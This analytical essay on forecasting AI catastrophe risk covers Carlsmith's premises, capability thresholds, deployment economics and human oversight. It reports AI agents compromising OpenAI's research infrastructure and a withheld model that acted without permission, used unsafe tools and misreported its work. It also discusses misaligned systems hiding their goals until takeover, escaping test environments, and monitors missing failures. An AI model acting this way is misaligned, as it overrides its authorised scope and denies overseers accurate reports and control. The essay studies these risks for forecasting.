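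Anthropic found that thresholds worked better for triggering precautions than for creating agreement. When it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it wrote that pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, and the company introduced the relevant safeguards even though it couldn't establish whether they had passed it. It had also hoped that the thresholds would help build a consensus about AI risks, but they mostly didn't, partly because its own uncertainty left it with a weak case for industry-wide action. In April, Anthropic reworded its threshold for AI research and development after readers queried its reference to AI doubling the rate of progress. The clairvoyant presumably couldn't have judged whether that had happened without knowing how to measure the rate.

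### Systems that fall just short on everything

Setting a separate threshold for each capability creates another problem. Stix and colleagues argue that loss of control could result from a combination of capabilities, and that individual thresholds are unlikely to reflect this. They base this on a literature review rather than measurements.

Suppose a plan requires an AI system to break into a network and then persuade an employee to approve a payment, and a developer has set a threshold of 80% for success at each step. Assume that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the other.

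| | All-rounder | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of breaking in | 75% | 90% |
| Chance of persuading the employee | 75% | 10% |
| Thresholds passed | None | One |
| Chance of completing the plan | 56% | 9% |

The thresholds flag only the specialist, though the all-rounder is about six times as likely to complete the plan.

One remedy is to set the threshold by whether a system can carry out a whole plan. OpenAI's second condition for the Critical level does this for cyber-attacks, since an attack from start to finish takes planning, technical skill and persistence together. So the argument is stronger against separate thresholds for separate skills than against thresholds in general. But someone would have to decide which plans matter, and Stix and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities a system would need to cause a loss of control, or on how much of each.

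Developers have also used different thresholds for the same general capability, so a system could meet one developer's threshold but not another's. For AI research, Stix and colleagues cite Anthropic's first threshold as of 2025, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Google DeepMind's threshold was whether its system had substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates.

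The systems that fall below every threshold can include all-rounders as well as weak systems. So a forecaster who uses several thresholds shouldn't assume that the branch below them carries almost no risk, even if each threshold seems low enough on its own.

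## How should the later premises depend on the degree?

A forecaster can keep a chain of premises without choosing a cut-off by working through the chain once for each degree of agency. If A, B and C are the premises after the one about agency, the total risk is

P(catastrophe) = Σ_d P(d) × P(A | d) × P(B | d, A) × P(C | d, A, B)

The symbol Σ_d means that we calculate the product at each degree d and add up the results. This is the weighted average from the response curve again, except that each point on the curve is now calculated from a chain of premises.

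The three risks in the running example (0.1%, 2.56% and 13.3%) can be broken down this way. All the figures are still invented.

| | Low | Medium | High | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of this degree | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |
| Deployment: people build such systems and use them widely | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.755 |
| Misalignment: some of them have faulty objectives | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
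| High-impact power-seeking: they do over $1 trillion of damage | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all humans lose power | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.245 |
| Product of the four premises | 0.1% | 2.56% | 13.3% | 5.04% |

The example uses deployment in place of Carlsmith's first two premises and counts disempowerment itself as the catastrophe. Three of the four premises become more likely as agency rises, roughly because more reliable agents are more useful to buyers and better at carrying out long plans.

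### Why multiplying the averages gives too little

Multiplying the four averages in the last column gives 2.96% (0.755 × 0.4 × 0.40 × 0.245), which is less than the true total of 5.04%. Each average is correct, but their product is too low because the high figures all belong to the same systems. If AI systems turn out to be highly agentic, deployment, power-seeking and disempowerment are all likely together.

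*A Model-Based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which describes an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument, gives the relevant formula. (The article comes from a project called Modelling Transformative AI Risk, or MTAIR.) For any two uncertain quantities x and y,

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

E is the average, and cov is the covariance, which is positive when x and y tend to be high together. In the example, the average of power-seeking times disempowerment is 0.1385 (0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5). Multiplying their separate averages gives only 0.098, because it leaves out the covariance of 0.0405.

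The averages alone don't determine the total risk. Suppose people became more cautious as agents became more agentic, so that the deployment figures ran 0.95, 0.8 and 0.5 instead of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. The average would still be 0.755, but the total risk would fall to 3.18%, because the most dangerous systems would be the least likely to be deployed. If a forecaster publishes only the four averages, readers can't tell which of these patterns the forecaster assumed.

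Misalignment adds nothing to the gap because its probability is 0.4 at every degree. Similarly, a forecaster can average over any other unknown that affects only one premise without adding to the gap. The gap comes from unknowns that affect at least two premises.

### Updating on the degree at each step

A chain of yes-or-no premises can also give 5.04% if the forecaster uses each premise as evidence about how agentic the systems are. Highly agentic systems are more likely to be deployed, so a forecaster who assumes deployment should raise their credence that the systems are highly agentic from 30% to 37.7% (0.3 × 0.95 / 0.755). Assuming that the systems then did a trillion dollars of damage should raise it much further.

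| Premises assumed true so far | Low | Medium | High | Credence in the next premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 40% | 30% | Deployment: 0.755 |
| Deployment | 19.9% | 42.4% | 37.7% | Misalignment: 0.4 |
| Deployment and misalignment | 19.9% | 42.4% | 37.7% | Power-seeking: 0.454 |
| All three | 4.4% | 37.4% | 58.2% | Disempowerment: 0.368 |

Multiplying the four credences in the last column gives 5.04% before rounding. The credence in power-seeking has risen from 0.40 to 0.454 and the credence in disempowerment from 0.245 to 0.368, entirely because conditioning on the earlier premises changes the likely degree of agency. Someone who updated on deployment but not on power-seeking would put disempowerment at 0.283 and the total at 3.9%.

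The total is close to Carlsmith's 5% by coincidence, since he assigns a lower probability to deployment and a higher one to power-seeking.

Credences produced by updating are hard to interpret in isolation because they depend on which cases satisfy the earlier premises. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a safety measure can lower the total risk while making the remaining catastrophes harder to recover from on average. Suppose a monitoring system prevented all high-impact power-seeking by low and medium systems but had no effect on high ones. The total risk would fall from 5.04% to 3.99%, but the probability of disempowerment given power-seeking would rise from 0.368 to 0.5, so anyone who looked only at that probability would think the monitoring had made things worse.

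In principle, the graded calculation is no more correct than a well-conditioned chain. Its practical advantage is that "what would highly agentic systems do?" seems easier to think about than "what would systems do, given that they have already done a trillion dollars of damage and I don't know how agentic they are?" But it requires more guesses, since the example needs twelve credences in the premises where the chain needs four.

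### The multiple stage fallacy

Carlsmith recognised this difficulty. He warned that people making multi-step estimates may not adequately imagine updating on the earlier premises, and so may treat the premises as less correlated than they are. He also warned that the result may depend too much on the number of premises, and that the conclusion could be true even if some premises are false.

The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier made much the same three complaints under the name "multiple stage fallacy". Jeff Kaufman (2016) quotes them at length in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, a reply to Yudkowsky. One of Yudkowsky's examples is the forecaster Nate Silver, who had split Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages and judged his chances poor. Yudkowsky suspected Silver had estimated the later stages while still picturing Trump as a weak candidate, although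 a Trump who had won the early stages would have been much stronger. Yudkowsky thought even people who know they should update their estimates tend to update too little when they only imagine the earlier stages coming true.

This is the same mistake as using 0.245 for disempowerment instead of 0.368. A candidate's strength affects every stage of an election, much as the degree of agency affects several premises of Carlsmith's argument.

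Yudkowsky objects to the number of stages because people tend to give middling probabilities to almost anything. Six premises at 50% each multiply to 1.6%. If someone splits each premise into two steps and readers give every step 50% again, the result falls to 0.02%, though nothing about the world has changed. To be consistent, a reader who gave a premise 50% should give its two halves about 71% each (0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5). He added that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

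Kaufman was partly defending himself, because Yudkowsky had called his estimate of the chance that cryonics would work (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) a "ridiculous and egregious" example. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps, as a footnote had explained. He saw no alternative route likely enough to matter, and he had wanted cryonics to work. But he agreed that it is really hard to imagine having seen several earlier steps come true, and said this was a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He also admitted that the first version of his estimate had so many categories of "other" failure that they added up to a 75% chance of failure.

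His positive case for the method is that businesses use it successfully to predict how many potential customers will get through each step towards a purchase. This comparison gives limited support, because a business can measure the fourth step among people who have already completed the first three, so its figure for that step is already conditional on the earlier ones. Nobody can observe a sample of worlds in which AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage and count how many end in disempowerment. The method's success in business shows that the multiplication is sound, which Yudkowsky didn't dispute, but not that people can supply the right numbers without data.

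Carlsmith made a three-premise version of the argument partly to check for such biases. It gives 4.6% (65% × 35% × 20%), close to the 5.1% from the six-premise version. He acknowledges that this agreement is weak evidence, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also notes that using very few premises can itself mislead, by hiding how many things have to happen.

Arguments that list many routes to disaster can contain the opposite mistake, which the title of one forum post calls a "reverse multiple-stage fallacy". If a reader assigns a modest-sounding 10% to each of ten independent routes, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A shared cause lowers this chance, although it raises the probability that every step in a chain holds. If all ten routes require highly agentic systems, they will tend to be open or closed together, and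 the chance of at least one will be lower than 65%.

### Catastrophes that skip a premise

Carlsmith accepts that his third warning applies to his own estimate, so he describes it as a lower bound. For example, someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity even without strong incentives, or deploy a misaligned one by accident. But he thinks his premises capture his main uncertainties, and says he would feel a lot less worried if he learned that one of them was false.

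Working through the chain at every degree captures some of the risk that a threshold leaves out, because weakly agentic systems get their own column. It still misses catastrophes that can happen without one of the later premises being true. Participants in a workshop on the MTAIR model thought a trillion dollars of damage was an unnatural intermediate step in some scenarios. A quiet takeover through manipulation and economic pressure might do little visible damage until it was complete. In the example, such a takeover would fail the power-seeking premise and be counted as safe.

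Sienicki and Sienicki handle this with a separate term. If E is an existential outcome and C is a specified large-scale catastrophe, then

P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(E and not C)

The last term covers outcomes such as a gradual, permanent loss of human control without any dramatic event. They don't estimate it, but leaving it out means assuming it is zero. A forecaster using the graded chain could add the same term at each degree.

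### What happens when people sample the premises

Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of his six premises, so their geometric average has to be about 86% to give the 40% at the top of his range and about 46% to give the 1% at the bottom. He also built a rough model that drew each premise's probability from a range of values. The model narrowed his overall range somewhat, but he noted that it failed to capture some kinds of correlation.

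In the running example, there is a 30% chance that the systems are highly agentic, in which case the risk is 13.3%. If a computer instead drew the deployment, power-seeking and disempowerment figures separately, each from its own row of the table, it would draw all three from the high column only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). The extremes would look much rarer than they are, and the average over many draws would be 2.96%, the same wrong answer as before.

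Two published models sample Carlsmith's premises more systematically. For *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about a modified version of the premises, assuming advanced AI is invented. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each picking one respondent's answer to the first question, another's to the second, and so on. The geometric mean of the results was about 1.6%, and roughly half were below 3%.

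The figure drops so far because one low answer can make the whole product small, and a high answer can't raise it again. For example, four answers of 60% followed by one of 10% give about 1.3%, and a final answer of 100% leaves it there. Bates concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

But a low geometric mean doesn't make a catastrophe less probable. The geometric mean of the risks in the running example is also 1.6%, and the probability of catastrophe is still 5.04%. The MTAIR article explains why the ordinary average is the right one for this question. When its modellers started from Carlsmith's figures and made each premise more uncertain, the median result fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the average hardly changed. If they had instead asked for the chance that six necessary safety measures all succeed, the same uncertainty would have made catastrophe look more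 likely. The direction of the effect depends on how the question is worded, so the effect can't be much evidence about AI.

Bates's practical advice holds despite this objection. If the risk could be either very low or very high, it is valuable to find out which, and his survey suggests which questions to investigate. In his simulations, beliefs about whether a misbehaving AI would go on to disempower humanity were among the best at separating low-risk results from high-risk ones.

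Neither model lets the premises vary together. Bates acknowledges that his method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters" and found no satisfactory way to fix it. The MTAIR article states that the covariances between premises are probably not zero, but its model treats them as independent. Bates's survey provides weak evidence of correlation. When he asked people directly for the overall risk, the average was 23.2%, higher than the 18.7% he got by multiplying the average answers for each premise. Positively correlated answers would produce a gap in this direction, but the gap could also arise because people's direct guesses don't match their step-by-step ones.

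One repair would be to draw a whole respondent at a time, keeping that person's answers together. This would preserve any tendency for pessimists about one premise to be pessimists about the others. It wouldn't help if each respondent had failed to update on the degree of agency when answering the later questions. To fix that, the computer has to draw a degree first and then take every premise from the column for that degree.

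The table also shows that the guesses for highly agentic systems need the most care. Raising the probability of disempowerment by 0.1 for these systems adds 0.8 percentage points to the total, while the same change for those in the low column adds only 0.06. *Discussion*, a chapter of a thesis on modelling AI risk, says more generally that knowing whether a probability is nearer to 0.1 or 0.9 is often enough for a decision. Here, that precision would be enough for most of the low column but not for the high one.

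### What else the premises share

Other factors besides the degree of agency probably affect several premises too. The MTAIR workshop participants found the later premises hard to estimate because Alignment Difficulty can be true in very different worlds. Responsible developers may have already deployed aligned systems that help with defence, warning shots may have led to a strong response, or a misaligned system may appear too suddenly for any response. A credence in disempowerment has to average over these worlds, weighted by how likely each is if the earlier premises are true.

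Suppose governments are equally likely to be competent or incompetent at dealing with highly agentic systems. If they are competent, the probability of power-seeking is 0.5 and the probability that it leads to disempowerment is 0.2. If they are incompetent, these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8. The averages are 0.7 and 0.5, as in the high column, but power-seeking is now evidence of incompetence. Once it has occurred, the probability of disempowerment is therefore 0.59 rather than 0.5, which raises the risk from highly agentic systems from 13.3% to 15.6% and the total risk to 5.7%.

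The formula allows for this, because each premise is conditional on the earlier premises as well as on the degree. A forecaster who considers only the degree when filling in the table will miss it. Splitting every column by the competence of governments would make it explicit, but would require twice as many guesses. Sienicki and Sienicki make the related point that safeguards that look separate may fail together if they depend on the same institutions or communications.

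### When the degree rises over time

So far, the degree of agency in the example has been a single number that AI systems eventually reach. Real systems become more agentic over several years, and during that time partial planners can harm people, but people can also learn from them.

A time-dependent estimate replaces the risk at each degree with a hazard rate for catastrophe, measured per year. Suppose partly agentic systems carry a hazard of 0.1% a year for three years, and more agentic ones then carry 1% a year for five. The probability of catastrophe over the eight years is

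1 − 0.999³ × 0.99⁵ = 5.2%

The first three years contribute only about 0.3 percentage points. The result also depends heavily on the forecast's end date. If the more dangerous period lasted ten years instead of five, the total would be 9.8%. Carlsmith notes that later end dates would raise his figures too.

The early years may matter more for what people learn than for the harm they bring. Partly reliable systems seem more likely than fully competent ones to try something harmful and fail visibly. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a warning shot during the first three years, and that it leads to reforms that halve the later hazard to 0.5% a year. The risk is then 2.8% with a warning shot and 5.2% without one, which averages to

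0.6 × 2.8% + 0.4 × 5.2% = 3.7%

Carlsmith gives some reasons to expect such a response. After a serious incident, companies might recall products, governments might pass laws, and countries might agree to ban certain systems. Nuclear accidents contributed to a large reduction in nuclear power use in countries such as the US. He expected a good number of warning shots before any really high-impact failure, which was one of his main reasons for giving Power-Seeking a 35% chance of being false.

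He also describes ways correction could fail. If capabilities improve very rapidly, people have less time to gain experience with failures and respond to them. In the example, a 60% chance over three years is about 26% per year. If the early period lasted only one year, the total risk would rise from 3.7% to 4.4%, even with two fewer years in which a catastrophe could happen.

Developers might also see the warnings and carry on, because safer methods are expensive and their competitors don't use them. Or there might be no warnings, because a misaligned system with long-term goals could behave well long after deployment, until it judged that seizing power was worth the risk of being caught.

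The hazard and the chance of a warning may also be correlated, because patient systems that hide their misalignment may be both the most dangerous and the least likely to give a warning. Suppose the later hazard is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5% a year, and the chance of a warning shot is 90% in the safer case but 30% in the more dangerous one. The average hazard is still 1% and the average chance of a warning is still 60%, but the total risk is 4.1% instead of 3.7%, because warnings come mostly when the hazard is low.

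## How does partial reliability affect the decision to deploy?

In the graded chain, the probability that people deploy AI systems widely rose from 0.5 for weakly agentic systems to 0.95 for highly agentic ones. Carlsmith gives an everyday reason to expect a rise like this. If engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stay in the air, people wouldn't fly, so we wouldn't see constant crashes. Similarly, if developers couldn't stop house-cleaning robots from killing cats, he expects the robots would be hard to sell at a profit. But companies already use AI agents that fail fairly often, so unreliability doesn't rule out deployment. How much of it buyers will accept depends on what they want the agent for and how much its failures harm them.

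### Does every incentive need reliable planning?

Carlsmith uses "incentives" in a broad sense. If people will pay for tables, and flammable wood is the cheapest material for making them, he would say there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would be just as happy with fire-resistant ones. So there can be strong incentives to build APS systems even if nobody specifically wants a system that plans.

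Usefulness is the incentive he gives most weight. Planning is a general way to get results in complex, unfamiliar settings that allow little trial and error, such as launching a product or designing an experiment. This incentive depends heavily on reliability, since someone who pays for a planner wants plans that work.

Developers might also build planners because the cheapest way to automate many different tasks could be to train one general planner with a broad picture of the world and then adapt it to each task. Each adapted system has to do its task well enough to sell, but if that task needs little planning, the system could sell well and still be bad at long plans.

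Planning might also be a by-product of a system's sophistication, as when a text predictor comes to plan internally. Such planning does not have to meet a minimum reliability before deployment, because nobody is deploying the system for its planning.

Carlsmith writes that he would take substantial comfort from learning that APS systems weren't uniquely useful. A forecaster who agrees should assign a probability of deployment that rises with reliability, but it should start above zero because companies may deploy poor planners for the two reasons besides usefulness.

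### A break-even rule

Suppose a buyer gains V if an agent completes a task, loses L if it fails, and pays c to check the work either way. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the buyer's expected gain is

pV − (1 − p)L − c

This is positive when

p > (L + c) / (V + L)

Let V = 100 and c = 5 (the figures in this section's worked examples are all invented). The agent then has to succeed more than 37% of the time if a failure costs 50, and more than 95% of the time if a failure costs 2,000. The same agent would meet the 37% requirement on tasks somewhat longer than its 50% time horizon, but would meet the 95% requirement only on tasks much shorter than its 80% horizon.

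The rule assumes that nobody would do the task otherwise. If a person could do it without fail for a wage w, the buyer would already have a gain of V − w, and the agent would have to beat that:

p > (V + L + c − w) / (V + L)

With L = 50 and a wage of 60, the minimum reliability that justifies deployment rises from 37% to 63% when the agent would take over an employee's work. An agent may therefore be reliable enough to do work that nobody has time for but not to replace an employee. So agents could spread quickly even though no model in Epoch AI's tests met Epoch's standard for an employee.

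Checking can lower the success rate an agent needs to be worth deploying, if it catches failures before they do harm. Without checking, an agent whose failures cost 2,000 needs a success rate of 95%. A check that costs 20 and catches nine failures in ten cuts the average loss per failure to 200, and the required success rate falls to 73% (220/300). This assumes that people keep catching errors at that rate even when errors are rare.

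We should therefore expect unreliable agents to spread first where failures do little harm or are easy to catch. Software development has both advantages, because automated tests catch many mistakes and developers can reverse a change they don't like.

Survey evidence fits this expectation. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, which the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June. The survey defined agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps on their own. This is close to Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning. Respondents counted as "scaling" agents if they had moved past experiments and pilots. They reported this most often in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, and few reported it in manufacturing. This doesn't prove that the cost of failure was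 the reason, since agents may simply be better at software than at factory work.

Among survey respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% reported scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Setting up an agent and a way to check it may be a fixed cost that large companies can spread over more tasks, but the survey didn't test this.

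The share of all respondents who attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, however, stayed at 37%. That question covered every kind of AI, so it can't show whether agents in particular pay for themselves. It also wouldn't detect larger profits from AI at companies that already reported some. Still, many companies seem to be deploying agents before they can see a return in their accounts. In the break-even rule, V is the value a buyer expects, so a buyer who overestimates it will accept an agent that isn't reliable enough.

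### Do cheap failures keep agents away from power?

Tasks in which failures do little damage can still give agents substantial access to power, as in IT and software engineering. A test may catch a faulty piece of code before it does much harm, but the agent that wrote it may have passwords to servers the whole company depends on. A manager who estimates L from ordinary bugs will get a small number, even if deliberate misuse of those passwords would be ruinous.

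AI research is a more worrying case, because the work produces the next generation of agents. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Agents wrote research code, monitored training runs and fixed infrastructure problems, though they did very little high-level planning. Most mistakes in such work are presumably easy to fix, since a researcher can rerun a failed experiment. But in July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and temporarily shut down a service it used for training. OpenAI doesn't identify these agents as the researchers' assistants, but the incident shows that agents working inside an AI company can reach systems that matter far more than any one task.

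The person who decides to deploy an agent may also bear only part of the loss if it fails. Carlsmith compares this to carbon emissions, where emitters don't pay for most of the damage. Suppose a failure costs society 2,000 but the company only 50. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time brings the company an average gain of 65 per task, while society as a whole loses 325 (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 2,000 − 5). Any agent with a success rate between 37% and 95% is worth deploying for the company but harmful overall.

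Competition can widen the gap, since a company that fears losing its market to a rival has more to gain from deploying early. Carlsmith doesn't think this is inevitable. Pharmaceutical companies also compete to be first, but they don't seem to be in a race to the bottom on safety, possibly because of regulation, legal liability and market forces. He also cites the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which cost the company an estimated $20 billion in direct costs. When developers have to pay for failures on that scale, the reliability they require before deploying is closer to what society would require.

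### Might buyers prefer moderate agency?

Grace doubts our assumption so far that buyers want as much agency as they can get and that only unreliability holds them back. She thinks people want goal-directed systems because they can state an objective and leave the strategy to the system. A less agentic tool could do nearly the same cognitive work, but a person would have to decide what to ask it for. Her weak pseudo-agents, which promote a goal without looking for every possible way to do so, provide some of this convenience.

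Grace argues that if stronger agents are as hard to control as people fear, they will also depart from their users' wishes in many smaller ways. Buyers would then choose a level of agency that gets them much of what they want without side effects that outweigh the benefits. As minor evidence, she notes that employers often prefer people who predictably follow the rules to people who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

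The break-even calculation shows when a buyer would agree with her:

| | Moderate agent | Strong agent, hard to control | Strong agent, well controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of success | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of success | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Loss from failure | 100 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Checking cost | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expected gain | 57 | −10 | 65 |

The strong agent succeeds more often in both versions, but the buyer prefers the moderate one unless developers can limit the harm the strong one does when it goes wrong. Grace's argument therefore applies mainly if alignment is difficult, which is also when widespread use of strong agents would be most dangerous. A forecaster who accepts the argument needs to lower the probability of deployment only in worlds where alignment is hard. Using one average probability for all worlds would overstate the risk.

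But buyers will only avoid harms that they notice and have to pay for. Grace concedes that the market would probably settle on more agency than is best for society, because some of the side effects harm people other than the buyer. Carlsmith worries more about misaligned agents that behave well enough to be attractive than about ones too erratic to be useful. A buyer who tested one of the better-behaved agents would see a high success rate and few signs of trouble, and would probably buy it.

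### People as the bottleneck

A year before Grace, Carlsmith gave a reason why demand might not stay moderate. In a planner built from several AI systems, like his automated chief executive, people can still handle some steps, including oversight. As the systems become faster and more sophisticated, he expects slower humans to become "a greater and greater drag", which would pressure companies to automate those steps too.

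There is some evidence of such a drag in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and review code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many who appeared not to use AI at the time of adoption might have been using it privately.

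Developers who adopted a tool that completes code as they type made 40% more commits (recorded changes to code). The increase reached 140% when they also used agents that work alongside the developer, and 180% when they added agents that work alone. But the number of projects they worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of software releases by 30%. On four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

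Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the stages that still need people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights for both inputs, is

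output = (0.5 × A⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the amount of code and H is the amount of human effort, both equal to 1 before AI arrives. Raising A by 180% raises output by only 24%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. Doubling human effort would have raised output by 21% before AI, but raises it by 83% after the increase in code.

Better coding agents make it more valuable to ease the load on the people who review their work. A company could hire more reviewers or let agents do the reviewing, and agents are likely to be cheaper once they are reliable enough. In the meantime, the review bottleneck makes further improvements in coding agents less valuable, which could slow demand for them. The study can't show which effect will be stronger. It also has no direct measure of software quality, leaves out software that companies build for internal use, and covers programming,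 where AI is further along than in most other work.

OpenAI's own researchers still step in often. Over the six months before its September report, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Some of the agents might have succeeded without help, so the figure doesn't give their success rate when working alone. But with intervention this common, a success rate measured with a researcher steering can't be used as p for an unattended agent, and the researcher's time should be counted in c. OpenAI's heavy use of agents suggests that they can be worth using even when they need this much help.

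### The model that OpenAI held back

In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's report, describes the model as better than its predecessors at doing challenging tasks from start to finish without human help. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe, and wasn't always honest about what it had done.

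Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness", a tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, and it seems to have had both a higher chance of success and a higher expected loss when it went wrong, much like the uncontrolled strong agent in the table.

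This is probably the best real example of Grace's argument, since a developer gave up a more agentic product because of its side effects. But it isn't evidence that demand has settled at a moderate level. OpenAI intends to make its future models safer and expects them to be even more capable. Its earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had improved in both respects. OpenAI found it better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and released it. Better training may therefore ease the trade-off that Jain described.

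OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after its agents' break-in that summer, and a developer with less to lose might have released the same model.

A company that holds back a model from release can still use it internally. Mint reports that many of the known security incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release. Carlsmith counts a system as deployed once it leaves testing for a position of real-world influence. He notes that a capable system might get there by escaping from its test environment, in which case no buyer or developer would have applied a break-even rule.

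### The shape of the deployment premise

The break-even rule can also be solved for the largest loss a buyer should risk at a given success rate:

L < (pV − c) / (1 − p)

With V = 100 and c = 5 again, the limits are:

| Success rate | Largest loss worth risking |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90 |
| 80% | 375 |
| 90% | 850 |
| 99% | 9,400 |
| 99.9% | 94,900 |

An agent that succeeds half the time is worth using for many low-stakes tasks. If the deployment premise requires only that people use agentic systems widely, its probability should rise early and then level off, as it does in the running example. Deployment in roles where one failure could be disastrous, such as running a power grid, should come much later, because each additional "nine" of reliability multiplies the acceptable loss from a failure by about ten. A forecaster who thinks a takeover would require access to such roles should estimate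 deployment in them separately, and expect it to stay low until agents are very reliable and then rise steeply. Agents would gain access through coding or AI research sooner.

The curve could also turn down at the highest levels of agentic planning if developers keep holding back their most agentic models. In the running example, lowering the probability of deployment for highly agentic systems from 0.95 to 0.8 reduces the total risk from 5.04% to 4.41%. To halve the total, that probability would have to fall to about 0.35. The reduction would be larger if developers held back mainly the misaligned models, because the systems they did deploy would then be safer on average. But a fall to 0.35 would require nearly every developer capable of building such systems to hold them back for years, and so far the only evidence of such restraint is one company's decision about one model.

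## How does partial reliability affect human oversight?

The harm an agent does depends on how often it fails and how many of its failures people catch. An agent that makes small mistakes every day gives people a reason to keep checking its work, and some of its failures may reveal a serious problem while it is still easy to correct. Carlsmith's 35% doubt about Power-Seeking rests partly on such warning shots. But as an agent improves, people see fewer failures and tend to check less, so they may miss a larger share of those that remain.

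### Why people stop checking reliable machines

The idea that good automation weakens supervision comes from factories and aircraft. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that engineers automate a process because a machine controls it better than a person, and then ask a person to check that the machine is controlling it properly. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens, and operators won't monitor a system effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

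Operators who only monitor a machine lose the skills they need to take over from it. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

She also warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". AI agents that repair their own mistakes could cause the same problem, since a user who sees only the finished work may not learn how close the agent came to failing.

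Psychologists call this kind of poor monitoring automation complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reviews the research and finds complacency in experts as well as novices, and more often when the machine is highly reliable. In one experiment, people detected more failures when the machine was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. In another, reliability affected complacency only when people had other work to do at the same time. This is usually the case with AI agents, because people delegate work to them so they can do something else.

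*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate the reliability of an imperfect aid, perhaps because they expected it to be flawless. A visible failure might therefore make them more careful for a while. But frequent failures don't guarantee careful checking. The paper also reports that people often keep relying on a poor aid to save effort, even though an aid that is right less than about 70–75% of the time can leave them worse off than having none.

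Checking less can also be a sensible decision. Suppose a check costs 5 and catches 90% of failures, each of which would cost the user 500 (all figures in this section's worked examples are invented unless the text gives a source). Checking is worth the cost only if the agent fails on more than about 1.1% of tasks (5/(0.9 × 500)). If the agent succeeds on 98.8% of tasks, the user checks everything, and 12 failures in 10,000 tasks go undetected. If the success rate rises to 99%, the user stops checking, and 100 go undetected. The user's total cost still falls from 56,000 to 50,000, but other people may be worse off if they bear part of the loss from each failure.

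### Can undetected failures peak at middling reliability?

People's catch rate could also decline gradually. The table shows what might happen over 10,000 tasks.

| Success rate | Failures | Share caught | Failures caught | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,000 | 99% | 1,980 | 20 |
| 98% | 200 | 70% | 140 | 60 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 20% | 2 | 8 |

As reliability rises from 80% to 98%, failures fall tenfold, but the share people miss rises thirtyfold, from 1% to 30%, so three times as many failures go unnoticed. From 98% to 99.9%, failures fall twentyfold while the share missed rises less than threefold, so fewer go unnoticed. People can't miss more than 100% of failures, so a large enough improvement in reliability must eventually reduce the number they miss.

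The peak in undetected failures depends on people checking the least reliable agent well. If they missed 30% of its failures, 600 would go undetected at 80% reliability, and the number would fall with each increase in reliability.

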